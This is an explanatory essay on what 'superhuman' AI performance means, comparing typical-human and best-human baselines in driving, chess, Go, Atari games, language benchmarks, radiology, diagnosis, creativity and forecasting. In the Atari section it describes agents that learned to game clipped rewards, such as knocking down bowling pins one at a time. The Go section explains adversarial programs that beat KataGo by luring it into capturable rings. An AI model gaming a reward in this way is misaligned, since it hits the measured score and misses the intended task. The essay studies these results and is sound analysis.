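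Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, tested the NIEON model for Waymo on computer reconstructions of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. They replaced the driver who had to respond to someone else's mistake, first with Waymo's software and then with NIEON. In the 16 cases that needed an emergency manoeuvre, the software prevented 12 collisions (75%) and NIEON prevented 10 (62.5%). The software also reduced the risk of serious injury by 93%, compared with 84% for NIEON.

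A difference of two collisions out of 16 is weak evidence about driving in general. The study also tested only braking and swerving. NIEON took over at the speed and position that Waymo's software had chosen, so the comparison left out the foresight that keeps good drivers out of emergencies. According to *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022), Waymo can also make the test stricter or easier by changing NIEON's response time.

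Even so, NIEON is a more demanding comparison than the average driver, and the Department for Transport suggests that it may resemble a careful and competent driver under some definitions. It does not represent the best human driver, because Waymo fitted its response times to ordinary people who were watching the road, and a racing driver might well react faster in a particular emergency. But no human could match NIEON's attention, which never lapses over millions of miles.

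Driving also shows why the best-human standard is sometimes useless. At the average rate of 0.21 serious crashes per million miles, somebody who drives 12,000 miles a year for fifty years can expect about 0.13 serious crashes. Nearly nine out of ten such drivers would have none, so we can't use crash records to identify the best one. A fleet can be compared with large groups of drivers, and the group average is usually the only figure based on enough crashes to be reliable.

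### What readers take "superhuman" to mean

The typical-human standard suits decisions about whether to replace people with AI, as long as those people are typical. A robotaxi may replace a taxi driver or a passenger who would otherwise have driven home drunk, and the two probably have very different crash rates. Waymo would like to compare its cars with taxi drivers but has found no suitable public data. A hospital whose surgeons are much better than average would harm its patients if it replaced them with a system that only beat the average surgeon.

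None of this requires the word "superhuman", which can lead readers to infer that no human does better. A patient who hears that a system is superhuman at diagnosis may see no point in a second opinion, even if 15% of doctors would have done better. "Better than 85% of the doctors tested" would give the patient a much more accurate idea in only a few more words. Mollick avoids the problem in his own post by defining the term and saying that the best people still exceed the AI, but a headline writer can easily copy the word and leave out the definition.

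People who prefer the looser usage could reply that requiring a system to beat the best human hides how much has changed. A system that outperforms most professionals can transform a profession long before it beats the best of them. This is a good reason to report such results prominently, but "above average" or a percentile would describe them just as well.

### Whether a high score makes anything superhuman

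Shannon Vallor, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, objects to calling today's AI superhuman, however well it scores. In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think* (2024), she takes the word to mean "human, but more so". Her example is Superman, who loves, grieves and doubts more intensely than ordinary people. Flying alone doesn't make him superhuman, since rockets fly too, and nobody calls cheetahs superhuman for outrunning us. In her view, AI systems have no consciousness, feelings or moral intelligence, so solving problems faster can't make them more than human.

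At a conference in September 2023, Vallor put this to Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who had warned about losing control of superhuman AI. She reports that Bengio thinks of such a system as one that will beat us at a "vast array of tasks". Vallor thinks this reduces a human being to a versatile machine for completing tasks, and she connects it to a long history of employers treating workers as inefficient equipment. She agrees with Bengio that dangerous AI systems need much better governance, but argues that people can make that case without calling the systems superhuman.

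A defender can answer that "superhuman at Go" describes only results in Go and implies nothing about love or grief. Burnell and colleagues similarly assess what a system can accomplish and leave open how it does so. Mollick agrees that the machines are very unlike us and compares them to an alien intelligence.

This answer is convincing for driving, where a pedestrian cares whether the car stops, not whether the driver has feelings. It is less convincing for GPT-4's emotional advice. That advice scored well partly because raters judged the text to be empathetic, but better wording would not satisfy someone who wanted another person to care about them.

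Vallor's objection applies equally to a program that beats every Go player in the world, so it doesn't favour either standard. But her reading of "superhuman" does count against the looser standard. She says a superhuman being might have human powers "to a degree that we don't", and one person in seven already matches or beats a system at the 85th percentile.

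## Chess, Go and Atari: how far the best human is from the average

Chess players have rated one another for decades, so in chess it is possible to work out how much the choice of human matters. An ordinary serious player has a rating of about 1500, the best human about 2840 and the best programs about 3700. The Elo formula converts the gaps into expected scores:

| Stronger side | Weaker side | Rating gap | Weaker side's expected score |
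|---|---|---|---|
| Best human | Ordinary serious player | 1340 | 1 point in about 2,240 games |
| Best program | Best human | 860 | 1 point in about 142 games |
| Best program | Ordinary serious player | 2200 | 1 point in about 316,000 games |

The best human is further above the ordinary player than the best program is above the best human. Programs in the wide range between the ordinary player and the best human are superhuman by the typical-human standard but not by the best-human standard. For example, a program rated 2200, roughly the level of a professional, would score 98% against the ordinary player and about 2.5% against the champion.

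Comparing people's ratings with programs' ratings requires some caution, because people earn theirs mostly against people and programs earn theirs mostly against other programs. Adding 200 points to every program's rating would not change any prediction about games between programs. The two scales can be lined up only through games between people and programs, and few people want to play a match they are certain to lose. If the programs' ratings were 100 points too high, the champion would score one point in about 80 games instead of 142. An error of that size hardly matters today, but it matters a great deal for deciding when programs first overtook the champion.

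Go has several rating systems and no agreed scale. Amateur ranks rise from 30 kyu for a beginner to 1 kyu, then from 1 dan to 7 dan for the best amateurs. Professionals have their own nine dan ranks. Among amateurs, a difference of one rank is worth about one handicap stone, an extra stone the weaker player gets at the start. A club player at 10 kyu is 16 ranks below a 7 dan amateur, a bigger gap than the usual maximum handicap of nine stones can cover, and the best professionals are stronger than that amateur.

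Match results are the best evidence of the gap between professionals and programs. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) reports that ELF OpenGo, a program from the late 2010s, won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals. A program 315 Elo points stronger than its opponents would win about 86% of its games, and would win 20 in a row only about 5% of the time, so ELF OpenGo's advantage was probably at least that large. KataGo, a newer program, could beat ELF OpenGo after about 3% of the training that its 2022 version received.

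### How long programs took to cross the human range

The research group AI Impacts has estimated how long computers took to get from the bottom of the human range to the top in several tasks:

| Task | Starting level | Final level | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner (1957) | Better than the best human (2006) | About 49 years |
| Go | Beginner (before 1987) | Better than the best human (2017) | Over 30 years |
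| English draughts | Beginner | Better than the best human | Over 30 years |
| StarCraft | Beginner (1998) | Strong professional (2018) | About 20 years |
| ImageNet (naming what is in a photo) | Untrained person | Trained person | 3 years |

The chess dates come from AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020). They start with a 1957 program rated about 800, a beginner's level. The rating comes from a graph in a book by the roboticist Hans Moravec, and AI Impacts could not find his source. The end date is better documented. In 2006, the program Rybka reached 2902 on the Swedish Chess Computer Association's rating list, when the highest rating any human had reached was Kasparov's 2851.

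AI Impacts did not use Deep Blue's 1997 victory as the end point, because winning one match doesn't prove that the machine had the higher rating. Stafford's *Superhuman intelligence already exists* puts Kasparov's rating at the time at 2795. One estimate puts Deep Blue at about 2850, which would give it an expected score of 58% against Kasparov and make it about equal to the best player today. So the date computers became superhuman at chess could be 1997 or 2006, depending on how convincing the evidence has to be.

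The 2006 date also relies on comparing ratings from a list of programs with ratings from a list of people. Between 1984 and 2006, the top rating on the Swedish list rose by about 58 points a year, so an error of 100 points in the comparison would move the date by less than two years. The best humans now also learn from programs, and AI Impacts thinks the human record, which Magnus Carlsen raised to 2882 in 2014, is probably higher as a result.

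In Go, the evidence for the early years is even thinner. Programs did not play in human tournaments, so AI Impacts relied on informed guesses, including some by David Fotland, who wrote one of the leading programs. For the end point, it used AlphaGo's win over Ke Jie in May 2017 and a result DeepMind announced that October. A new version had beaten the May version in 89 of 100 games, which corresponds to a gap of about 363 Elo points. If the May version could win more than 11% of its games against Ke, the new version should win more than half. This inference depends on measuring strength in Go with a single number, and KataGo's later defeats show that this doesn't always work.

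StarCraft is a video game in which players build bases and command armies in real time. Korzekwa (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, dates beginner-level AI play to the game's release in 1998, based on private conversations with people who write StarCraft programs. Korzekwa's end point is December 2018, when DeepMind's AlphaStar beat the professional Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz 5–0. Komincz seems to have finished 13th in that year's championship standings, so the win put AlphaStar among strong professionals but not above all of them. Korzekwa adds that AlphaStar compares less well with humans when it is limited to giving commands no faster than a person can.

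AI crossed the range of human performance fastest by far on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, where it took three years according to AI Impacts (2020). But the ImageNet range runs from an untrained person to a trained one, which is much narrower than the range from a chess beginner to the world champion.

The time a system takes to go from beating the typical human to beating the best human, the two senses of "superhuman", depends on who counts as typical. In chess, it is 49 years if the typical human is a beginner, and at least 21 years if the typical human is an ordinary serious player. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* reports that the best program on the Swedish list had a rating of 1631 when the list began in 1984, and that programs passed the best humans in 2005. A program rated 1631 was already better than the ordinary serious player.

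The interval is shorter if the typical human is a professional. At 58 points a year, a chess program would need about 11 years to get from 2200 to Kasparov's record. In Go, AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, who was outside the top 300, in October 2015 and the top-ranked Ke Jie only 19 months later. By the best-human standard, calling AlphaGo superhuman after the Fan match would have been wrong only briefly, whereas the same claim about a chess program in 1984 would have been wrong for about two decades.

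### One games tester against the world records

The best human players of chess and Go are well known, but researchers who test learning programs on video games have had to choose a human for comparison. In 2015, DeepMind published results for the deep Q-network (DQN), a program that learned 49 games for the Atari 2600, a home console from the 1970s, using only the picture on the screen and the score. DeepMind compared it with one professional games tester, not necessarily a champion player, who had practised each game for about two hours.

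Atari games award points on very different scales, so DeepMind converted each result into a human-normalised score, which Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions* gives as:

H = 100 × (agent - random)/(human - random)

Here "agent" is the program's score, "random" is the score from pressing buttons at random, and "human" is the tester's score. Random play gets 0% and the tester gets 100%, so a program that gets more than 100% has beaten the tester.

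In Space Invaders, random play scored 148, the tester 1,652 and DQN 1,976, according to *Human-Level Control without Server-Grade Hardware* (2021), which reproduces DeepMind's figures. DQN's human-normalised score is:

100 × (1,976 - 148)/(1,652 - 148) = 100 × 1,828/1,504 = 121.5%

By this measure DQN is better than human. But the world record for Space Invaders was 621,535 in July 2019. With the record in place of the tester's score, the result is:

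100 × (1,976 - 148)/(621,535 - 148) = 100 × 1,828/621,387 = 0.3%

The tester would get 0.2%. Measured against the record, the program and the tester are almost equally bad at Space Invaders. The same calculation for two other games gives:

| Game | Random | Tester | DQN | World record | DQN relative to tester | DQN relative to record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space Invaders | 148 | 1,652 | 1,976 | 621,535 | 121.5% | 0.3% |
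| Breakout | 1.7 | 31.8 | 401.2 | 864 | 1,327% | 46% |
| Video Pinball | 16,257 | 17,298 | 42,684 | 89,218,328 | 2,539% | 0.03% |

Of the three games, Video Pinball is DQN's best by one measure and its worst by the other. The formula divides by the tester's margin over random play, which was only 1,041 points, so almost any competent result looks enormous.

For *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019) collected the records in the table from Twin Galaxies, a website that tracks video game records. They found records for 58 of the 61 games they studied. In the median game, the record was about 44 times as far above random play as the tester's score was. They call the tester's scores a beginner baseline and argue that using them to claim superhuman performance is misleading.

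Toromanoff and colleagues then trained Rainbow, which combines six improvements to DQN, and Rainbow-IQN, their own extension of it. Published results had put Rainbow at about 200% of the tester's level in the median game. Measured against the records, their Rainbow agent had a median of 2.8% and Rainbow-IQN had a median of 3.1%. Rainbow-IQN beat the record in 4 of 58 games.

Some of the failures were mistakes that a person who had read the rules would probably not make. In training, the agents received at most one point of reward at a time, however many points the game awarded. In Bowling, Rainbow-IQN therefore learned to avoid strikes and knock the pins down one by one, which earned it more separate rewards. In Bank Heist, it collected the same bonus over and over until time ran out.

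However, world records are a harsh comparison partly because of playing time. Record holders often played for several hours, while most researchers stop an agent's game after 5 or 30 minutes. To make the comparison fairer, Toromanoff and colleagues let their agents play for up to 100 hours. Rainbow-IQN then beat four records, compared with none under a five-minute limit. In three of those four games it was still scoring after 100 hours, so it may have beaten the record through endurance rather than better play.

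The other problem is that a record is the best single game anybody has reported, whereas researchers report an agent's average. Even the record holder's average would fall below 100%. A fairer test would compare the agent's average with a top player's average, or the agent's best game with the human record, but nobody has published the top players' average scores across all these games.

DeepMind later developed Agent57, the first agent to beat the tester in all 57 games of the standard set. In *Agent57*, Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020) describe the tester's scores as a sign of "reasonable performance" and acknowledge that they may underestimate what humans can do. Earlier agents had beaten the tester by more than ten to one in some games while learning almost nothing in others, so doing reasonably well in every game was an advance in breadth, which the tester's scores are good enough to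 measure.

Agent57 did much better against the records than Rainbow-IQN had, but its results varied widely between games. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) gives its average scores after 90 billion frames of play. In the first twelve games in alphabetical order, Agent57 beats the 2019 record in three: Alien, Assault and Battle Zone. It scores almost six times the record in Assault but only 1% of the record in Asteroids, which is still more than twice the tester's score. The same paper introduces MEME, an agent that learns from far less play. After a billion frames, MEME beats the record in two of the twelve games, but in one of those, Bank Heist, the reported uncertainty is larger than the score.

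Other researchers have adopted the records as the test. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) lists records for all 57 games and argues that agents were still far from superhuman, although DeepMind's agents had by then beaten the tester in every game. *Generalized Data Distribution Iteration* (2022) counts the games in which an agent equals or beats the record, and uses that number as evidence of "real superhuman performance". A count is useful because one very high score, like Agent57's in Assault, can't make up for failures in other games.

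Researchers still use the tester as a benchmark. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) uses human scores that it attributes to DeepMind's 2015 paper, but researchers disagree on what those scores were. The 2026 paper lists 6,951.6 for the human in Ms. Pac-Man, while *Human-Level Control without Server-Grade Hardware* lists 15,693 and cites the same source. DQN's 2,311 points are 30% of human performance with the lower figure and 13% with the higher one.

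### Programs that beat champions and lose to amateurs

By 2022, KataGo was the strongest publicly available Go program and far better than any professional. Wang and colleagues wanted to know whether an opponent looking for a weakness could beat it. They trained a second program, the adversary, by having it play against a fixed copy of KataGo and learn only from its own moves. Go programs ordinarily play themselves to become good at Go in general, whereas the adversary was trained only to beat KataGo.

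The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind under the scoring rules. This worked almost every time when KataGo played without searching ahead. Wang and colleagues then blocked this attack by changing when KataGo could pass, and trained a new adversary.

The new adversary exploits a more serious weakness. It lures KataGo into forming a large ring of connected stones, then surrounds and captures the whole ring. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at more than 99%. It often detects the danger only one move before the capture, although a human amateur can see it earlier.

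The adversary won 97% of 1,000 games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move, a measure of how much it searches. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo at that setting is already much stronger than the best human. With ten million visits, which can take over an hour per move on a good home computer, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games.

But the adversary plays Go so badly that amateurs beat it. The results form a circle: KataGo beats professionals, who beat amateurs, who beat the adversary, which beats KataGo. Elo ratings cannot describe this, because each player would need a higher rating than the next.

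Humans can also carry out the attack, so KataGo's losses can't be dismissed just because the adversary had unfair advantages. The adversary had unlimited practice against a copy of KataGo that never learned from its defeats, and it could look up how KataGo's network would respond to any position. No human champion has had to face an opponent with these advantages.

Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong amateur player, learned the method by studying the adversary's games. He then won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public Go server, without a computer's help. He also won after giving the bot nine handicap stones. A human professional with that advantage would beat any opponent, human or machine, almost every time. Other people have since used the same kind of attack to beat several other leading Go programs.

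KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its training games from positions where the attack was already under way. The original adversary soon stopped winning, and lost all 50 games against a May 2023 version that used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the improved version, and it won 47% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits, with a slight variation on the same attack.

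Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested a later KataGo and two other defences. One of these alternated between attack and defence for nine rounds, so that KataGo could learn from each new adversary. For the other, they replaced KataGo's type of neural network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. They suspected that the old type of network might have trouble recognising large rings. The table gives the results against newly trained adversaries:

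| Defence | Visits per move by the defended program | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Extra training on attack positions (KataGo, May 2024) | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence, against the last adversary in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence, against a separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did help. The separately trained adversary needed less than 5% of the computing used to train the defended program, but its win rate dropped to 4% when that program used 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues also found that it takes little computing to protect a program against any one attack that doesn't change. But a new adversary can find a variation that looks much the same to a person and still works against the program. All of the defended programs were easier to trick than a human, and a human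 expert could carry out several of the new attacks by hand.

Whether KataGo meets the best-human standard depends on what it means to outperform someone at Go. KataGo easily outperforms Pelrine if that means getting better results against the same opponents, because it would beat professionals who would beat him. But Pelrine outperforms KataGo if it means winning head-to-head. For chess players, the two definitions almost always give the same answer, so nobody has had to choose between them.

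KataGo's average results would barely show its weakness if few of its opponents knew the trick. A discussion on the forum LessWrong, *At what point is Ai judged to have “superhuman performance”*, proposes a separate stage for programs like this. A program first outperforms people in normal play, then enters an "adversarial stage" in which people can beat it with tactics designed against it, and finally can't be beaten even with those tactics. The opening post puts chess programs in the last stage and AlphaStar in the adversarial one, because AlphaStar beat a top StarCraft player but lost to people who exploited its habits.

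A high win rate is less reassuring when the opponent is trying to make the program fail. An opponent who knows where a game-playing program goes wrong can steer towards those positions every time, whereas if a system misreads 5% of X-rays, patients can't arrange to be in that 5%. Comparing a system's average results with the best human's therefore works better for X-rays than for Go, and it would be a poor guide for a system that has to resist fraud or hacking.

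The same discussion suggests reporting two players: the highest-ranked person the program beats more than 40% of the time, and the lowest-ranked person who beats it more than 60% of the time. For a chess program, the first is the world champion, and no one qualifies as the second. For the 2022 version of KataGo, the first is also the world's best player, but the second is an amateur.

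## Language, medicine, creativity and forecasting: results that depend on who was tested

Chess and Go players have public rankings, so researchers can identify the best players to compare with a program. Nobody ranks people by how well they understand a paragraph or diagnose a rare disease. To get a human score in these fields, researchers have to recruit a group of people, and whom they recruit often determines whether a system looks superhuman.

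### Language tests and the crowdworkers who took them

In the late 2010s, researchers began to rank language systems on public leaderboards that also listed a human score. One leaderboard, SuperGLUE, combined ten tests of English. In one test, BoolQ, the system reads a passage and answers a yes-or-no question about it. In another, Word in Context (WiC), it decides whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. By 2023, the best systems had beaten the human score on six of the ten tests, and the human entry ranked eighth overall. On SQuAD2.0, a reading comprehension test based on Wikipedia articles, humans ranked 30th.

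Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, looked into where the human scores had come from. Here are four of the tests:

| Test | Who supplied the human score | How their answers became one score | Human score | Best system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | Five crowdworkers per question, on 100 of 3,245 questions | Majority vote | 89.0 | 92.4 |
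| MultiRC | Four native speakers, on all 166 items | Majority vote | 81.8 | 89.6 |
| RTE | Five workers per question, on 500 of 3,000 questions | Majority vote | 93.6 | 96.0 |
| WiC | Four people, on 300 of 1,400 questions | Average of individual scores | 80.0 | 77.7 |

For BoolQ and five other tests, the "human" on the SuperGLUE leaderboard was a committee of five fairly good crowdworkers (people who do small jobs online for pay). Each had scored at or above the median in a training round.

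A majority vote can be much more accurate than the individual voters. If each of five workers is right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right about 94% of the time. Real workers tend to get the same questions wrong, so the gain is usually smaller. The WiC score measures a typical individual and the BoolQ score measures a group, but the leaderboard listed both as human performance.

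The human score on BoolQ is also imprecise because it rests on only 100 questions. The workers got 89 right, but chance could easily have moved their score anywhere between about 83 and 95, a range that includes the best system's 92.4. If they had answered all 3,245 questions, the margin of error would have been about one point either way.

Pay varied a lot too. Workers on most of the SuperGLUE tests earned $23.75 an hour, but those on the ReCoRD test earned $3.60. The original SQuAD paid $9 an hour and advised workers to answer five questions in two minutes. Declerck and colleagues suspect that low pay explains part of the systems' lead on ReCoRD. A tired worker hurrying to finish may read much less carefully than he could.

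Some of the official answers were wrong. The answer key for one MultiRC question, about what affects an object's motion, lists "Mass of the object" as correct but "The object's mass" as incorrect. When 25 participants at a conference in Copenhagen tried six WiC questions, the majority disagreed with the official answer on three. Six questions are too few to show how much of the test is doubtful, but they suggest that some of the human "errors" were reasonable readings.

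Errors in the answer key lower people's scores more than machines'. Suppose 5% of the official answers are wrong. Someone who understands every passage will score 95%, whereas a system trained on thousands of similar examples may learn to reproduce the mistakes and score 97%. In CommitmentBank, another SuperGLUE test, the official answer is usually "true" if a statement appears word for word in the text and "false" if it appears in negated form. A system can learn that rule without understanding the text. Declerck and colleagues also describe an earlier study of GLUE, SuperGLUE's predecessor. Keeping only the questions on which five people all agreed shifted the comparison in the humans' favour by more than three points on average.

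The human score in the original SQuAD measured agreement between people. The researchers scored one worker's answer against the other workers' answers, which they treated as correct. If one person highlights "Paris" and the others highlight "in Paris", the first answer is not an exact match, even though nobody has misunderstood anything.

Declerck and colleagues found no real evidence either that the language systems of the time were superhuman or that people were still better. The leaderboards supported only the weaker claim that the best systems outscored small groups of crowdworkers. Nobody had sought out the best readers, as IBM sought out Kasparov to play Deep Blue. The language systems they assessed are now obsolete, but the old human scores are no more reliable when compared with stronger systems.

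### Four radiologists and one X-ray program

CheXNet is a program for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays. Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues (2017), in *CheXNet*, compared it with four radiologists at Stanford University on 420 images and reported that it performed at a level "exceeding practicing radiologists". The radiologists had 4, 7, 25 and 28 years of experience, and one specialised in the chest.

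The comparison used the F1 score, which combines two kinds of accuracy. Precision (P) is the share of the flagged X-rays that really show pneumonia, and recall (R) is the share of the pneumonia cases that get flagged:

F1 = 2PR/(P + R)

If a radiologist flags 50 X-rays and 20 of them show pneumonia, P is 0.4. If there were 40 cases in all, R is 0.5, and F1 is 0.4/0.9, or about 0.44. The results were:

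| | F1 |
|---|---|
| Radiologist 1 | 0.383 |
| Radiologist 2 | 0.356 |
| Radiologist 3 | 0.365 |
| Radiologist 4 | 0.442 |
| Average of the four | 0.387 |
| CheXNet | 0.435 |

CheXNet beat the radiologists' average and three of the four individual radiologists. It was therefore superhuman by the typical-human standard, with radiologists as the group, but not by the best-human standard. The top radiologist's lead over it was so small that it could easily have been due to chance.

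Testing four people also reveals little about a whole profession. If one radiologist in a random sample of four does better than the program, the share of all radiologists who would do better could be anywhere from about 1% to 80%.

A more basic problem is that nobody knew which patients had pneumonia. Rajpurkar and colleagues scored each radiologist against the answers of the other three and of CheXNet, and scored CheXNet against all four radiologists. The F1 scores therefore measure agreement among the radiologists and CheXNet. A radiologist who noticed faint signs that everyone else missed would have scored worse, so this design could not have identified the best human even if she had taken part.

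The radiologists and the program also worked without the patient's history or a side view of the chest, both of which a doctor normally has. The result is about reading a single image, which is only part of a radiologist's job.

### Generalists on cases meant for specialists

Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, works through a case in steps. It asks for information, orders tests and revises its diagnosis as the results arrive. In October 2026, the journal *Science* published a study of it, which the company announced under the title *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), the results were:

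| Cases | MAI-DxO | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| 304 complex cases, physicians without references | 83% | 22% |
| 304 complex cases, physicians with textbooks and online references | 83% | 36% |
| More typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% |

The complex cases came from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which publishes cases that are unusually hard to diagnose. Allowing the physicians to look things up cut the system's lead from 61 points to 47. On the more typical cases, its lead was 33 points.

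An earlier version of the study gave the physicians less help. King and Nori (2025), in *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, announced that the system had diagnosed up to 85% of the journal's cases, more than four times the physicians' rate. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, point out that those 21 physicians, who averaged 20%, were generalists barred from using search engines or consulting colleagues. In the 2026 version, which allowed references, the system scored 83% and the physicians 36%, a ratio of about 2.3. The system's score barely changed, so most of the drop in the ratio came from the physicians' higher scores.

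The physicians in the *Science* study were generalists too. In a hospital, a generalist would normally call in a specialist for a baffling case, but the study didn't include specialist teams, which could matter a great deal. Ten hypothetical specialists from ten fields might each solve 85% of the cases in their own field and 20% of the rest. If the cases are spread evenly across the fields, each specialist working alone solves 0.1 × 85% + 0.9 × 20% = 26.5% of them. If every case goes to the right specialist, together they solve 85%, slightly more than MAI-DxO.

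Microsoft can reply that it compared one system with one doctor at a time, and that few doctors could match the system across so many fields. That fairly describes the study, and the results support calling MAI-DxO much better than the typical generalist at diagnosing written cases. They don't show whether it would beat the specialist who would treat the patient.

The cases were also simulations, so they didn't test treatment or patients' health afterwards. Microsoft plans a study with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, a Boston hospital, in which patients will talk to the system and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians'.

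Researchers at that hospital and Harvard Medical School had already tested an OpenAI model on the records of real emergency patients, grading its diagnoses at three moments between arrival and admission. The model matched and often outperformed doctors, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026). This result, too, applies to the doctors who took part and doesn't show that the model beats the best diagnosticians.

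### Average ideas and the best ideas

Psychologists often test creativity by asking for unusual uses for ordinary objects. *Best humans still outperform artificial intelligence in a creative divergent thinking task* (Koivisto and Grassini, 2023) compared 256 people with three chatbots on this test, using a rope, a box, a pencil and a candle. The chatbots' answers were more creative on average, partly because many people gave some poor answers. But the best human ideas matched or exceeded the chatbots' best.

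Both results depend on the sample. Some of the poor ideas may have come from people who weren't trying hard, which would make the human average too low. But 256 people also have many more chances than a few people to produce one outstanding idea.

*Divergent creativity in humans and large language models* (Bellemare-Pepin et al., 2026) compared language models with 100,000 people. In the main test, people and models list ten words that are as different from one another as possible, and a computer scores how far apart the meanings are. Some models, including GPT-4, beat the average person. But the more creative half of the people averaged a higher score than any model, and the top tenth were further ahead.

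A model can score below the average of the top half of people and still beat most people. If scores follow a bell curve, that average lies at about the 79th percentile, so a model at the 75th percentile would fall short of it while outscoring three people in four. Such a model is clearly superhuman by the typical-human standard but clearly not by the best-human standard, and with 100,000 people tested, neither result depends on which people happened to take part.

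The test measures only a small part of creativity, since a list of unrelated words doesn't have to be useful or beautiful. GPT-4 is also an old model, so the study doesn't settle how the newest systems compare.

### Forecasters, alone and in crowds

Forecasting has the advantage that predictions can eventually be checked against what happened. Researchers usually grade them with the Brier score, (f - o)², where f is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way.

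ForecastBench is a test that uses questions about events that haven't happened yet. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, give these average scores from its first round, in the summer of 2024:

| Forecaster | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Superforecasters, combined | 0.096 |
| General public, median forecast | 0.121 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.122 |
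| GPT-4o | 0.133 |

Superforecasters are people with an exceptional record of predicting events. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the best models, was much less accurate than they were, but almost as accurate as the public.

But "the public" here means the median of many people's forecasts on each question, which cancels out many individual mistakes, rather than the forecasts of a typical person. Suppose three people forecast three events, all of which happen. Each person gives one event 90%, one 80% and one 20%, and each event gets one forecast of each value. Everyone's average score is (0.01 + 0.04 + 0.64)/3 = 0.23. The median forecast is 80% every time, which scores 0.04, so the group does far better than any of its members.

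Lee and colleagues therefore think that the best models had probably already overtaken the average individual by a wide margin. The same model was better than the average individual, about equal to a crowd of ordinary people and worse than a crowd of experts. The superforecasters' score is also a combined one, so it doesn't show how the model compared with the single best forecaster. These models are more than two years old, and Lee and colleagues found that forecasting scores improve as models get better in general, so the 2024 ranking shouldn't be read as current.

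Human forecasters don't know the outcome when they make a prediction, so a fair forecasting test also has to keep it out of the model's training data and search results. Some early claims of near-superforecaster performance relied on events that had happened before the model's training ended. Others relied on tests in which the model's web searches returned articles written after the event.

### What a sound baseline needs

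*Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* (Wei et al., 2025) reviewed 115 human baselines and found widespread shortcomings in their design and reporting. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited 101 tests in which models answer questions about images. It found that 49 had a human baseline, and only one of those stated how much time people had.

The number of people needed depends on the claim. A few dozen may be enough to estimate an average, but not to show that hardly anyone is better. If a system beats every one of n randomly chosen people, then with 95% confidence the share of the population that could still beat it is below:

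1 - 0.05^(1/n)

The table also gives the percentile that the best person in such a sample typically reaches:

| People tested | Share who could still be better | Typical percentile of the best person tested |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 53% | 84th |
| 21 | 13% | 97th |
| 300 | 1% | 99.8th |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 99.9th |

A system that beats four out of four experts may still be worse than half the profession. To support the claim that it outperforms 99% of the profession, it must be tested against about 300 people.

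CheXNet scored about level with the best of the four radiologists tested, but it could have been clearly behind the best of a larger group. The four radiologists' scores have a standard deviation of about 0.039. If all radiologists' scores followed a bell curve with that spread and the same average, the best of four would typically score about 0.43 and the best of a thousand about 0.51. CheXNet's 0.435 would roughly match the best of four but be far below the best of a thousand. This is only an illustration, because four scores are too few to estimate the spread reliably.

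A large sample doesn't help if it contains the wrong people; testing a thousand generalists, for example, doesn't show how a system compares with heart specialists. OpenAI addressed this in GDPval, a set of 1,320 work tasks from 44 occupations, by having professionals with an average of fourteen years' experience write the tasks and grade the results blind. Margondai and colleagues report that the best model of 2025 did at least as well as the human expert in just under half of the tasks. That would make it about average among experienced professionals, which is much more informative than a win over crowdworkers.

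The people tested also need a reason to try. Developers spend months improving a system before they test it, and Declerck and colleagues recommend making a comparable effort with people by training them properly and paying them more. Even experts make careless mistakes. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, experts scored 65%, or 74% after the researchers discounted errors that the experts recognised. A system that scored 70% would beat the experts only if those errors counted.

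Even when humans and AI systems get equal time, which side scores higher can depend on how much time they get. Margondai and colleagues cite a comparison on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, in which the best systems scored about four times as high as human experts when both had two hours. When both had 32 hours, the humans scored twice as high as the systems. Newer systems can work productively for much longer, but any comparison at a single time limit could miss a reversal like this.

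Equal tools are harder to define. A language model has already learned from an enormous amount of text in training, so taking textbooks away from both the model and a doctor does not make a test fair. It makes more sense to let people use whatever they would use at work and to report what that was. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological knowledge, asks developers to describe the resources people had, how many took part, their qualifications and how the developers recruited them.

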